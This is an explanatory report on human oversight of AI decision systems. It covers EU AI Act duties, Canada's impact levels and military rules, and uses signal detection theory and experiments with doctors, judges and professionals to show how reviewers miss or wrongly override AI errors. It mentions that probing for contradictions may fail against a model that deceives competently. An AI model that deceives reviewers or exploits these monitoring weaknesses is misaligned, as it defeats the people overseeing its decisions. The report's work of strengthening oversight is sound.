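Risk, autonomy and context, the three factors in paragraph 3, can vary independently. A refused mortgage usually does more harm than a refused store card, so the risk differs even if the same model makes both decisions. Autonomy rises if the lender stops requiring approval for each decision and instead allows a limited time to veto it. The context changes if most applicants have irregular incomes of a kind the model has rarely processed. But the Act has no formula for calculating the number of officers or minutes per file from these factors. Apart from the two-person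 rule, it leaves providers and deployers to judge how much oversight is needed.

Paragraph 5 is the Act's most specific oversight rule, but its exception covers the areas where a false match could lead to an arrest or a deportation. A member state could waive the second check for police uses like the one that led to the wrongful arrest in Detroit.

### What deployers must do

Article 14 mostly binds providers. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they find a serious risk, they must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use in the meantime. A lender using AI to judge creditworthiness must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use, and describe its oversight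 measures in that assessment.

A regulator could cite the words "authority" and "support" against a lender whose managers routinely restore the system's decisions, or whose officers have 20 seconds per file. But no article sets a workload limit. *Better together* finds that the Act only partly achieves its aims for fairness, in part because it contains too little on how organisations should arrange oversight and nothing on how long oversight should last.

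None of these duties applies yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, so a lender that launches early may avoid the duties for years.

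The Commission proposed the delay largely because the technical standards were late. A provider that follows an official EU standard can presume that it meets the corresponding requirement. When Laux and Ruschemeier published their article in July 2025, the European standards bodies had not published any standards for the Act. The Commission also missed a February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems are high-risk. *Better together* mentions an international guideline on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, which was under development in 2025.

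### Canada's impact levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which has applied to federal departments since 2019, is more definite about when a person must decide. Before launching a system, a department fills in a questionnaire about matters such as whose rights the decision affects, how long the effects last and whether anyone can reverse them. The score puts the system at one of four impact levels.

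| Impact level | Share of the maximum score | Typical effects | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | up to 25% | Little or none, brief and reversible | The system may decide |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | The system may decide |
| III | 51–75% | High, lasting and hard to reverse | A human must make the final decision |
| IV | over 75% | Very high, permanent and irreversible | A human must make the final decision |

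Precautions can move a system down a level. If a department earns at least 80% of the points available for mitigation, the method cuts the system's impact score by 15%. A system that scores 55% would be at level III, but the cut lowers its score to about 47% and puts it at level II, where no human has to make the final decision. The rule rewards safeguards, but it also means that good paperwork can remove the requirement for a human decision even when the effects on people haven't changed.

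The directive doesn't bind a private lender. Its levels are easier to apply than the AI Act's "commensurate" standard. A department also can't decide for itself that a level III system needs only a veto window. But a required final decision is a gate that a civil servant could satisfy by approving every file unread, unless other duties, such as training, prevent this.

### Weapons

The AI Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, and the rules for weapons are looser. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 (January 2023 version) requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a human in the loop for every strike, and because it concerns weapon systems, it is a poor fit for planning software like the system used before the strike on Minab. In November 2026 Presidents Trump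 and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. According to China's account, reported by Thorbecke in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. Even a written commitment to keep humans "involved" would be vague, because the word could describe an officer who chooses a target or one who signs a list of a thousand.

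### Can the rules deal with automation bias?

As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, Article 14 is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, but they find several problems with how it does so.

Article 14 places the duty to address automation bias on providers alone, although deployers control some of its causes. Providers control the interface and the instructions, while deployers control workload, training, staffing and time pressure. Even if a provider added a warning to the manual, a lender could still give its officers 500 files a day. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 26 should be read together with Article 14, so that deployers share the duty to the extent that they control the causes. They call this reading plausible, but no court has yet confirmed it.

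Awareness of automation bias is also a poor requirement, because an officer can understand the bias and still approve a wrong refusal at the end of a long day. Shorter shifts might prevent some of these errors without making anyone more aware. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that because Article 14 requires effective oversight, a provider can't comply just by issuing a notice and must check whether its measures work.

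Proving a breach would be hard. One bad decision doesn't show bias, because careful officers also make mistakes, and re-running a lender's review process as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on psychologists to examine the conditions officers work under. Time stamps, for example, might reveal that an officer approved 60 refusals in ten minutes.

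The parties may sometimes disagree about what the right decision was. Suppose a hiring system selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the provider's own fairness minimum of 80%. The employer's overseer might still judge the selection fair, because selecting one more woman would make the rates equal. EU discrimination law, which does bind the employer, relies more on context than on a fixed percentage, so neither the provider's threshold nor the overseer's opinion settles the matter.

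A focus on over-reliance can also lead officers to override the system too often, because providers may protect themselves by filling the screen with doubts about every output. If the lender's officers wrongly overturned just 3% of its 9,800 right decisions, they would create 294 new errors, more than the 200 they were there to catch. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest the EU may accept some human error to keep decisions in human hands. But Article 14 is meant to protect people's rights, and an applicant who is wrongly refused a loan is no better off because an officer, rather than the system, made the mistake.

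They also identify a way for providers to avoid the oversight duties. Article 6(3) lets a provider decide that a system on the Annex III list isn't high-risk, for instance because it only looks for patterns in decisions people have already made and isn't meant to replace or influence those decisions without proper human review. But a reviewer who over-relies on the system can let it influence the decisions anyway, and nobody checks the provider's assessment in advance. This exemption matters less for the lender, because the same article treats any Annex III system that profiles individuals as high-risk, and a model that predicts whether a person will repay is profiling that person.

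Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards to refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, so that the requirements can change as evidence accumulates, without an amendment to the Act. It would help most if the standards required organisations to test their own overseers. Laux and Ruschemeier call such testing a possible gold standard, but they think legislators will find it too costly to require everywhere.

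### Can a switch protect better than a gate?

Baum and Laux argue that a well-run on-the-loop arrangement under Article 14 may protect people better than the in-the-loop arrangement that Article 22 of the GDPR seems to demand. As worded, Article 22 depends on whether a human took part in the decision, and an officer who clicks "approve" 10,000 times counts as taking part. Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee the system effectively, which they can do without handling every file.

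The lender's case shows why this could be true. At 20 seconds per file, reviewing all 10,000 decisions takes about 56 hours a month, and few officers would find a seasonal contract in 20 seconds. In the same 56 hours, officers could spend ten minutes on each of 333 files. If the lender chose files with a high chance of error, such as refusals of people with irregular incomes, its officers might correct far more mistakes. This advantage depends on being able to identify those files, because 333 files picked at random would contain only about seven errors.

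The argument is strongest against the wording of Article 22 alone. In practice, the EU guidelines reject token involvement, the Amsterdam court rejected a symbolic review, and the UK has written "meaningful" into its statute. Baum and Laux also compare a switch that works well with a gate that works badly. A veto window protects no one if nobody watches it, and a gate can protect people well if the officer has time to read each refusal.

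A good switch doesn't take the lender outside Article 22 either. If officers only have a window in which to veto the system's decisions, every refusal that no officer reviews is an automated decision, however skilled the officers are. An EU lender would still need one of the exceptions, and the data protection authorities interpret "necessary" for a contract narrowly. Unless a law authorised the automation and set its own safeguards, the lender would also need staff who could hear a refused applicant and change the decision.

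## How well people catch an AI system's mistakes

An officer who reviews the lender's decisions can miss a wrong decision or overturn a right one. Psychologists analyse such tasks with signal detection theory. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs. Gaube and colleagues take the same approach, and describe overseers as searching for cues that something is wrong, which they may miss through inattention, weak motivation or lack of training.

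### Hits and false alarms

The hit rate, H, is the share of the system's wrong outputs that the reviewer catches and corrects. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer overrides. Neither rate means much alone, because a reviewer could get a hit rate of 100% by overriding everything or a false-alarm rate of zero by overriding nothing.

Signal detection theory assumes that each file gives the officer an impression of how suspicious the decision looks. Wrong decisions look more suspicious on average, but some right decisions look odd and some wrong ones look fine. The officer overrides when the impression is stronger than some cut-off. Two numbers then describe the officer's performance:

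- **Sensitivity**, d′ = z(H) − z(F), measures how well the officer can tell wrong decisions from right ones. At zero, the officer is guessing.
- **The criterion**, c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], measures how much evidence the officer demands before overriding. A positive value means the officer is reluctant to override, and a negative value means the officer does it readily.

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations above or below the middle of a bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0.

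Suppose the lender's officers catch 60% of wrong decisions and overturn 3% of right ones. Since z(0.60) is about 0.25 and z(0.03) is about −1.88, their sensitivity is about 2.13 and their criterion about 0.81. They are good at telling wrong decisions from right ones and are reluctant to override. But they correct 120 of the month's 200 wrong decisions and overturn 294 of the 9,800 right ones, which raises the number of wrong decisions from 200 to 374. Only 29% of their 414 overrides are right.

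When a decision has only two possible outcomes, such as approving or refusing a loan, overriding a wrong decision always makes it right. Review of such decisions reduces the number of mistakes only when pH is greater than (1 − p)F, where p is the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate. At the lender's error rate of 2%, the hit rate has to be more than 49 times the false-alarm rate. Officers who catch 60% of the errors therefore reduce mistakes overall only if they overturn fewer than about 1.2% of the right decisions.

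### Why rare errors slip through

When errors are rarer, a suspicious-looking file is more likely to be fine. A sensible officer therefore demands more evidence before flagging one, and so misses a larger share of the errors that remain. In the standard version of the theory, the officer makes the fewest mistakes with the criterion c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′, where p is the share of files with errors and d′ is the officer's sensitivity. The table applies this formula to 10,000 decisions, with d′ fixed at 2.13.

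| Share of decisions that are wrong | Wrong decisions | Wrong decisions caught | Hit rate | Right decisions overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,324 | 66% | 344 |
| 5% | 500 | 189 | 38% | 68 |
| 2% | 200 | 45 | 22% | 19 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 4 | 8% | 2 |

At the lender's 2% error rate, officers who use the best criterion, about 1.82, leave 174 wrong decisions a month, compared with 200 without review. Of those 174, 155 are system errors that the officers missed. A low hit rate therefore doesn't prove that officers are lazy or biased, since even a careful officer who minimises wrong decisions would miss most of the system's errors. Officers who keep the lower criterion of 0.81 catch far more errors, but this makes sense only if missing an error is nearly nine times as bad as creating one.

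The table is also optimistic, because it assumes that sensitivity stays the same however rare errors are. An officer who sees one wrong decision in 50 files gets little practice at recognising errors, and attention drifts when nearly every decision is correct. Researchers usually make errors much more common in experiments, because at a 2% error rate a participant would have to review 500 cases to see ten errors.

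### Doctors given wrong advice

Unlike a laboratory analyser, which gives a doctor a measurement to interpret, an AI system often supplies the interpretation itself. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, people seldom examine the assumption that a model's accuracy carries over to the clinician who uses it.

A randomised trial in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested how wrong AI advice affects physicians' diagnoses. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. In the summer of 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT's GPT-4o model. Half were offered unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted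 errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of the physicians chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Physicians offered sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those offered flawed advice. The two groups' first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. These averages understate the effect of flawed advice, because the flawed-advice group also received sound advice in three cases. If both groups did equally well on those, the flawed-advice group was right in only about 62% of the cases with planted errors. Bad advice still misled physicians despite their training. But every physician had access to ChatGPT, so the trial didn't test whether an imperfect model leaves physicians better or worse off than no model.

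A trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026 tested whether doctors notice when an AI system gets worse. According to Neely's *A human in the loop is not a control* (2026), 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI whose reliability the researchers lowered from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. In the last stage, the researchers also made what the physicians saw not match what they heard. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%.

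At 90% reliability, the physicians would have done better by accepting every answer the AI gave. At 0% reliability, they could be right only by rejecting its answer, so they caught at least 58% of its errors at that stage, close to the 60% assumed for the lender's officers. Yet only 12.5% volunteered that the system had got worse, and 37.5% said so when asked directly. Many physicians evidently rejected individual answers without concluding that the system had failed, or at least without reporting it. At a hospital, that could leave the people responsible for systemic oversight unaware of the problem.

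The trial tested only one skill, 38% of participants were still in training, and few real systems fail so abruptly. The paper reporting it presents the results as initial evidence. Neely doubts that a credit officer who approves outputs fifty times a day would do better, although nobody tested this.

Other medical evidence is less worrying. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a real-world trial in which a classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't. This suggests the physicians weren't copying the chatbot's assessments, but it doesn't show whether they would have caught a serious error. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, AI help appeared to support diagnosis. Some results hinted that physicians relied on it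 too much when it was wrong, but the comparison was inconclusive.

### Research that strengthens a wrong belief

Reviewers seem likely to catch more mistakes if they have more time and can look things up. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 106 freelancers both. Over several weeks, the participants answered 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they estimated the answer, read GPT-4's answer with its reasoning, researched online for about 20 minutes and then gave a final estimate. They knew that GPT-4 was right "most of the time, but not all of the time"; its actual accuracy was 75%.

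Of the 106 participants who saw GPT-4's answers, half also received its suggestions about what to check. They got 73% of the questions right, and those without the suggestions got 74%. Neither group improved on GPT-4's own 75%. Another ten people, using only web searches, averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone who saw GPT-4's answers, but this may be luck because the group was so small.

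After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. This happened even in a later group who could earn $15 for each right answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that supports existing beliefs. They suggest that when participants found support for any claim in an answer, they grew more confident in the whole answer. Similarly, an officer who confirms a farm worker's address, employer and bank balance may feel surer of a refusal that is wrong only because of a misread seasonal gap in income.

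In an earlier experiment, 192 participants could question the model instead of searching the web. For each of four questions, they gave an initial answer and then talked freely with GPT-3.5 for about seven minutes. The model had answered exactly one of the four wrongly when asked directly beforehand. Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the model's original answers. Half of them had first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which helped when the model was wrong but did not help significantly overall.

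The participants reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's original answer was wrong, a hit rate of about 38%. Their overall accuracy implies that they ended up wrong in about 18% of the cases where the model had been right. These rates give a sensitivity (d′) of only about 0.6, compared with 2.13 for the lender's imagined officers. Even 0.6 overstates their sensitivity, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model had switched to the right answer by itself during the conversation.

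In 40 of the others, participants got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the right answer from its replies to different questions, or did both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions probably wouldn't work against a model that is consistently wrong or deceives people competently. Both experiments used models from 2023. A stronger model would presumably make fewer mistakes, but they might be harder for a non-specialist reviewer to detect.

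### Influence without obedience

People can reject much of a system's advice and still absorb its bias. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports evidence of this from a European Commission Joint Research Centre experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

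The researchers first asked 528 members of the public to add up numbers for five minutes and to play a game in which they borrowed money and decided how much to return. They used the results to train models that predicted who would do well. Each professional then made 12 choices between two of these people, as if hiring or lending, and was paid according to how a chosen applicant had performed. Of the professionals, 460 chose alone, and 474 had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The remaining 477 had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the professionals which AI they had, warned that the generic AI could lead them to discriminate, and showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade.

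Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either system. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to accept a system's advice, rather than automation bias.

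But the discriminatory AI still changed who was chosen. Professionals without AI favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI, which also led to discrimination against Italians. "Algorithm aversion" therefore describes how often the professionals followed the advice, not how much it affected their choices.

The researchers had told the professionals about the bias and the screen displayed it, so they didn't need to detect it. But following the AI paid better than correcting it. Thirteen participants discussed their choices in follow-up interviews and workshops. They tended to put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the professionals had epistemic access to the problem, but their pay discouraged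 fitting intentions. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that checks by individuals aren't enough to prevent discrimination, and that organisations should also monitor outcomes.

A recommendation can also change how much evidence people demand. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) showed 290 people in the UK sets of 16 words, some misleading, and asked whether a particular theme was present. A control group had no AI. Three groups received recommendations that were right 70% of the time, alone, with an explanation, or with a tool for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group could explore the evidence but received no recommendation.

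Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. But participants in the three groups with recommendations accepted a theme on weaker evidence, with a criterion 0.19 to 0.34 lower than the control group's. The group that explored without a recommendation had roughly the same criterion as the control group and took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for the group that saw only a recommendation.

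In this experiment, a hit meant recognising a theme that was really there, so the results don't directly measure how well people catch an AI's errors. But they do show why counting mistakes isn't enough, since a similar shift at the lender could replace some wrong approvals with wrong refusals without changing the total. Participants who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from false ones, but their criterion was no different. Benk and Miller conclude that expertise gives no protection against the shift. The participants were lay people, so whether trained officers would resist it is still unknown.

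### Judges and risk scores

Judges show little sign of deferring too much to algorithms. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on the scores that courts, mostly in the United States, use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. Several studies found that judges often override the recommendations. In Virginia, one such tool's influence declined over time.

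The best evidence comes from the first randomised field trial of such a tool, which covered 1,891 cases. Researchers randomly varied whether judges saw recommendations from the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on nine factors. Judges who saw the recommendations followed them 70% of the time. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael and Imai, 2024) found that the recommendations didn't make judges' decisions about cash bail more accurate. It also found that the score and a large language model would each have done worse than the judges if used alone.

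The trial was disappointing for AI assistance, but it is encouraging evidence about oversight because judges who saw the recommendations and rejected some of them did better than the score would have done alone. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that the score was unnecessarily harsh, recommending cash bail too often.

A better algorithm might reverse the result. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues in which a machine-learning model's release decisions reduced crime by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. The judges in that study gave too much weight to the current charge. They were most likely to release high-risk people whose current charge was minor, and they treated low-risk people as dangerous if the charge was serious. Such comparisons are difficult because researchers can only estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released.

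Judges also differ in how well they override an algorithm, and their overrides can bring in prejudice as well as relevant knowledge. In a study of 62 judges by Angelova and colleagues, some did better than the algorithm. These judges were less likely to release defendants with aggravating circumstances or charges of violence against an adult, and they seemed to make good use of details outside the score. Judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although an address does little to predict whether someone will misbehave before trial. In Virginia, judges who departed from the tool's advice tended to give Black defendants longer sentences.

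### People with AI against AI alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments and measured differences in performance in standard deviations (Hedges' g). People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that people and AI together beat the better of the two by 0.46 when people were stronger than the AI, but fell short by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. One explanation, from signal detection, is that as a system improves, it produces fewer errors for a reviewer to correct and more correct outputs that a reviewer could wrongly change, so the same false-alarm rate leads to more of these wrong changes.

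The problem persists with newer AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. Their October 2026 results cover 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35).

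The second figure rests on only 171 effect sizes, because few experiments also tested the AI alone. Results varied widely between experiments, and the human checks of the agents' work were small. Many of the experiments also studied people using AI to do a job, not people assigned to oversee it. MIT Sloan reports that creating content was one of the more promising uses of combining people with AI in the 2024 analysis, whereas reviewing the lender's files involves making decisions. The averages therefore can't predict how the lender's officers would perform, but they give the lender a reason to compare its reviewed decisions with the system's unreviewed ones and with those officers would make without AI.

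### Where reviewers do catch errors

People seem to catch errors best when they have relevant information that the system lacks. The better judges used details that the score left out. In an experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people using a chatbot outperformed both the chatbot alone and people alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and concluded that the participants probably succeeded partly because they knew some facts the chatbot didn't. On factual questions, people who exchanged more than one round of messages with the chatbot were less likely to be right. This could be because participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answers to the rest.

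In their 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues similarly found that combinations of people and AI did better when they handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, because experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways, but it fits the idea that a second opinion is most useful when it draws on something new.

Independent information helps only if it is relevant and the reviewer gives it the right weight. The judges who relied on out-of-state addresses used information outside the score, and it made their decisions worse. A reviewer who has access to other sources may still not use them independently. The freelancers could search the internet, but they had already read GPT-4's answer before they started.

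The lender's officers are therefore likely to be much better at catching some kinds of error than others. An officer who opens the farm worker's file can find the seasonal contract, but will probably miss errors that show up only across many files, such as a slight overestimate of the risk of lending to people with several short jobs. An overall hit rate of 60% could mean that officers catch nearly all the misread contracts and almost none of the subtler errors, so the lender should measure the hit rate separately for each kind.

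## Designing and testing the reviewer's job

The number of errors the lender's officers catch depends partly on how the lender designs their job. The lender controls what they see first, what the screen shows beside the system's answer, how many files they get and whether they ever decide a case alone. Researchers have tested some of these choices, mostly in short experiments.

### Judging before seeing the system's answer

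Normally an officer opens a file and sees the system's decision straight away. The lender could instead have the officer read the file and record a decision with a reason before seeing the system's decision. If the two agree, the decision goes out; otherwise, someone takes a second look.

The officer's first view then can't simply echo the system's output, a problem that worried the UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights. The method also narrows the search for errors. Suppose officers working alone are right about 90% of files, and their mistakes are unrelated to the system's. They would disagree with 180 of its 200 wrong decisions and 980 of its 9,800 right ones. About one in six of those 1,160 disagreements would be a system error, compared with one in 50 files overall. But if the lender always sided with the officers, it would end up with 1,000 wrong decisions a month instead of 200. A disagreement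 should therefore lead to a second look, not an automatic override.

The main drawback of judging first is the time it takes, because someone has to read every file properly. The evidence for it is also incomplete. Green counts it among the designs that help. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who explored the evidence without a recommendation kept their usual standard of proof. But the freelancers studied by Recchia and colleagues all wrote down an estimate before they read GPT-4's answer, and they still grew more confident in its wrong answers. Neither experiment compared judging before seeing the AI's answer with judging after. A quick guess about an unfamiliar question may also protect people less than a considered decision by a trained officer would.

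### A traffic light beside the advice

A behavioural nudge changes how a screen presents a choice without removing any option. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial of such a nudge with 72 physicians trained in AI. Each worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of them, the same proportion of bad advice as in the earlier trial in Pakistan.

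The control group of physicians saw only ChatGPT's recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, meant to give them realistic expectations, and a traffic light with an accuracy rating for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw this extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9 points).

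This is good evidence that the package helped, but the trial tested both cues together, so it can't show which one mattered. The traffic light also gave physicians new information about the case, beyond reminding them to be careful. Some may have trusted the light instead of ChatGPT, which works only while the models behind the light don't share ChatGPT's weaknesses. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, warn that an AI evaluator can make the same errors as the system it evaluates.

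The light would be less useful to the lender because wrong decisions are rare. If it turned red for just 5% of correct decisions, officers would see 490 false warnings a month and at most 200 true ones, and might soon learn to ignore it.

### Warning reviewers about bias

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tested a chart that warns people about ethnic bias in an AI system. Their 48 participants, lay people in the United States, decided whether to grant parole to candidates with profiles adapted from real criminal records. Each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with an AI recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and the chart. The recommendations were right exactly half the time and the researchers generated the charts at random, so neither could help anyone predict who would reoffend.

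The researchers measured unfairness as the gap between each participant's accuracy for Black and white candidates. The average gap was 27 percentage points when people decided alone, 17 with recommendations and 11 with the chart. The gap between male and female candidates shrank similarly, while overall accuracy stayed at about 60%.

Chance alone could produce this pattern. A person who makes eight decisions judges only four Black and four white candidates, so one lucky guess changes the accuracy for one group by 25 points. An unbiased person who is right 60% of the time would show an average gap of about 27 points over 8 decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. The gaps in the study are close to or slightly below these figures. The unequal numbers of decisions therefore seem to have mattered, although Daish and colleagues concluded from a simulation they ran beforehand that the numbers didn't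 matter.

When participants refused parole, they were also right more often with the chart (63%) than alone (45%). Daish and colleagues don't know why. But the chart made the tool harder to use and didn't significantly change how often people agreed with the AI. The lender would need a trial with equal numbers of decisions before relying on such a display.

### A job people can do for months

A reviewer who is bored or unsure what the job is won't catch many errors, however good the interface. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports on four workshops with 12 people who had experience grading in computer science or psychology. The participants had 20 minutes to oversee a language model's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer.

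Most participants started by grading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. They found this inefficient and frustrating, and realised they couldn't check everything. They then proposed checking mainly answers with zero or full marks, unusual answers, or the work of students who had narrowly failed. Some preferred to check whatever was easiest or most fun.

People's feelings about the work depended on which errors they were looking for. One participant checked answers with full marks and felt bad about taking points away. Another in the same group looked for students whom the AI had wrongly failed, and enjoyed the work more. Loan officers might also prefer looking for applicants who were wrongly refused, so a lender that let them choose which files to review could miss many wrong approvals.

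The participants then sketched better interfaces. Two groups left out the accept-or-reject decision for each test because it drew people back into grading. In Baum and Laux's terms, removing that decision turns the overseer from a gate into a switch. Other sketches had reminders to take breaks, a separate area for special cases and a "Board of Shame" for sharing odd answers with colleagues.

Faas and colleagues combined these ideas with research on job satisfaction into twelve design considerations, including varied work, a clear role, feedback on the effect of an intervention and a tolerable workload. Some of them conflict. For example, a humanlike AI "colleague" might make the work more pleasant but also bias the overseer. The workshops didn't measure how many grading errors people caught, so the considerations are worth testing but unproven.

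### Losing the skill to check

Officers who rarely decide cases themselves may gradually lose the ability to recognise a bad decision. The best measured case of such skill loss comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for spotting polyps in late 2021. It compares colonoscopies that doctors carried out without the tool in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

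The study didn't randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so a change in patients or workload might explain part of the drop. It also measured how well doctors worked alone, not how well they caught the tool's mistakes. Still, a doctor who overlooks more polyps will probably also notice fewer of the ones the tool misses.

Reid and colleagues recommend reserving a proportion of decisions for people, to keep them engaged, maintain their skills and produce training data for the AI. The lender could reserve 5% of its applications, or 500 a month, which would take about 83 hours at ten minutes each. But if officers are right 90% of the time and the system 98%, 50 of those applicants would get a wrong decision instead of 10. The lender can avoid much of this harm by comparing the officer's decision with the system's and resolving any difference before telling the applicant. The comparison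 also shows how accurate the officers are without help.

Nobody has shown how many reserved cases are enough. The Polish doctors still did some examinations without AI after the tool arrived, but their detection rate in those examinations fell. Practice may work better if people also learn which of their decisions were wrong.

### Why the override rate isn't enough

Many organisations can easily count how often reviewers override a system. The table shows why the lender can't judge its officers by that number. It uses the signal detection figures from the previous section and adds officers who override the system at random.

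| How officers review 10,000 decisions | Overrides | System errors caught | Right decisions overturned | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competently, but override readily | 414 (4.1%) | 120 | 294 | 374 |
| At random | 414 (4.1%) | 8 | 406 | 598 |
| Competently, and override only on strong evidence | 64 (0.6%) | 45 | 19 | 174 |
| Not at all | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 |

Competent officers and officers who override files at random can have the same override rate of 4.1%, although the competent officers catch 120 errors and the others about eight. The officers who leave the fewest wrong decisions override only 0.6% of files, which a manager could easily mistake for rubber-stamping. An override target would make matters worse, since officers could meet it by changing decisions at random.

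### Override rates in public systems

Poland's job centres used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could apply for. Clerks could change the result, but did so in just under 1 in 100 cases, according to early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. That is close to the rate of the lender's most careful officers, so the rate alone doesn't prove that clerks were approving results blindly.

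The clerks almost never overruled the profiling, but other evidence suggests that they were not agreeing with it on the merits. They were overworked, as the EDPS noted, and they feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a change. In an official evaluation, 44% of job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work.

The count may also have missed some human influence. In *Profiling the unemployed*, Niklas reports that many clerks treated the computer as the final decision-maker, but others adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person expected. Clerks selected the interview answers from fixed lists themselves, so a clerk who chose answers to get a particular result wouldn't have needed an override.

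In Catalonia, prison staff use RisCanvi, a protocol that rates inmates' risk of reoffending and of other incidents. About 100 staff members, called validators, check the ratings. An official quoted in AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* estimated that the validators' rating matches the algorithm's in at least 95% of cases. The estimate covers risk ratings, not parole decisions.

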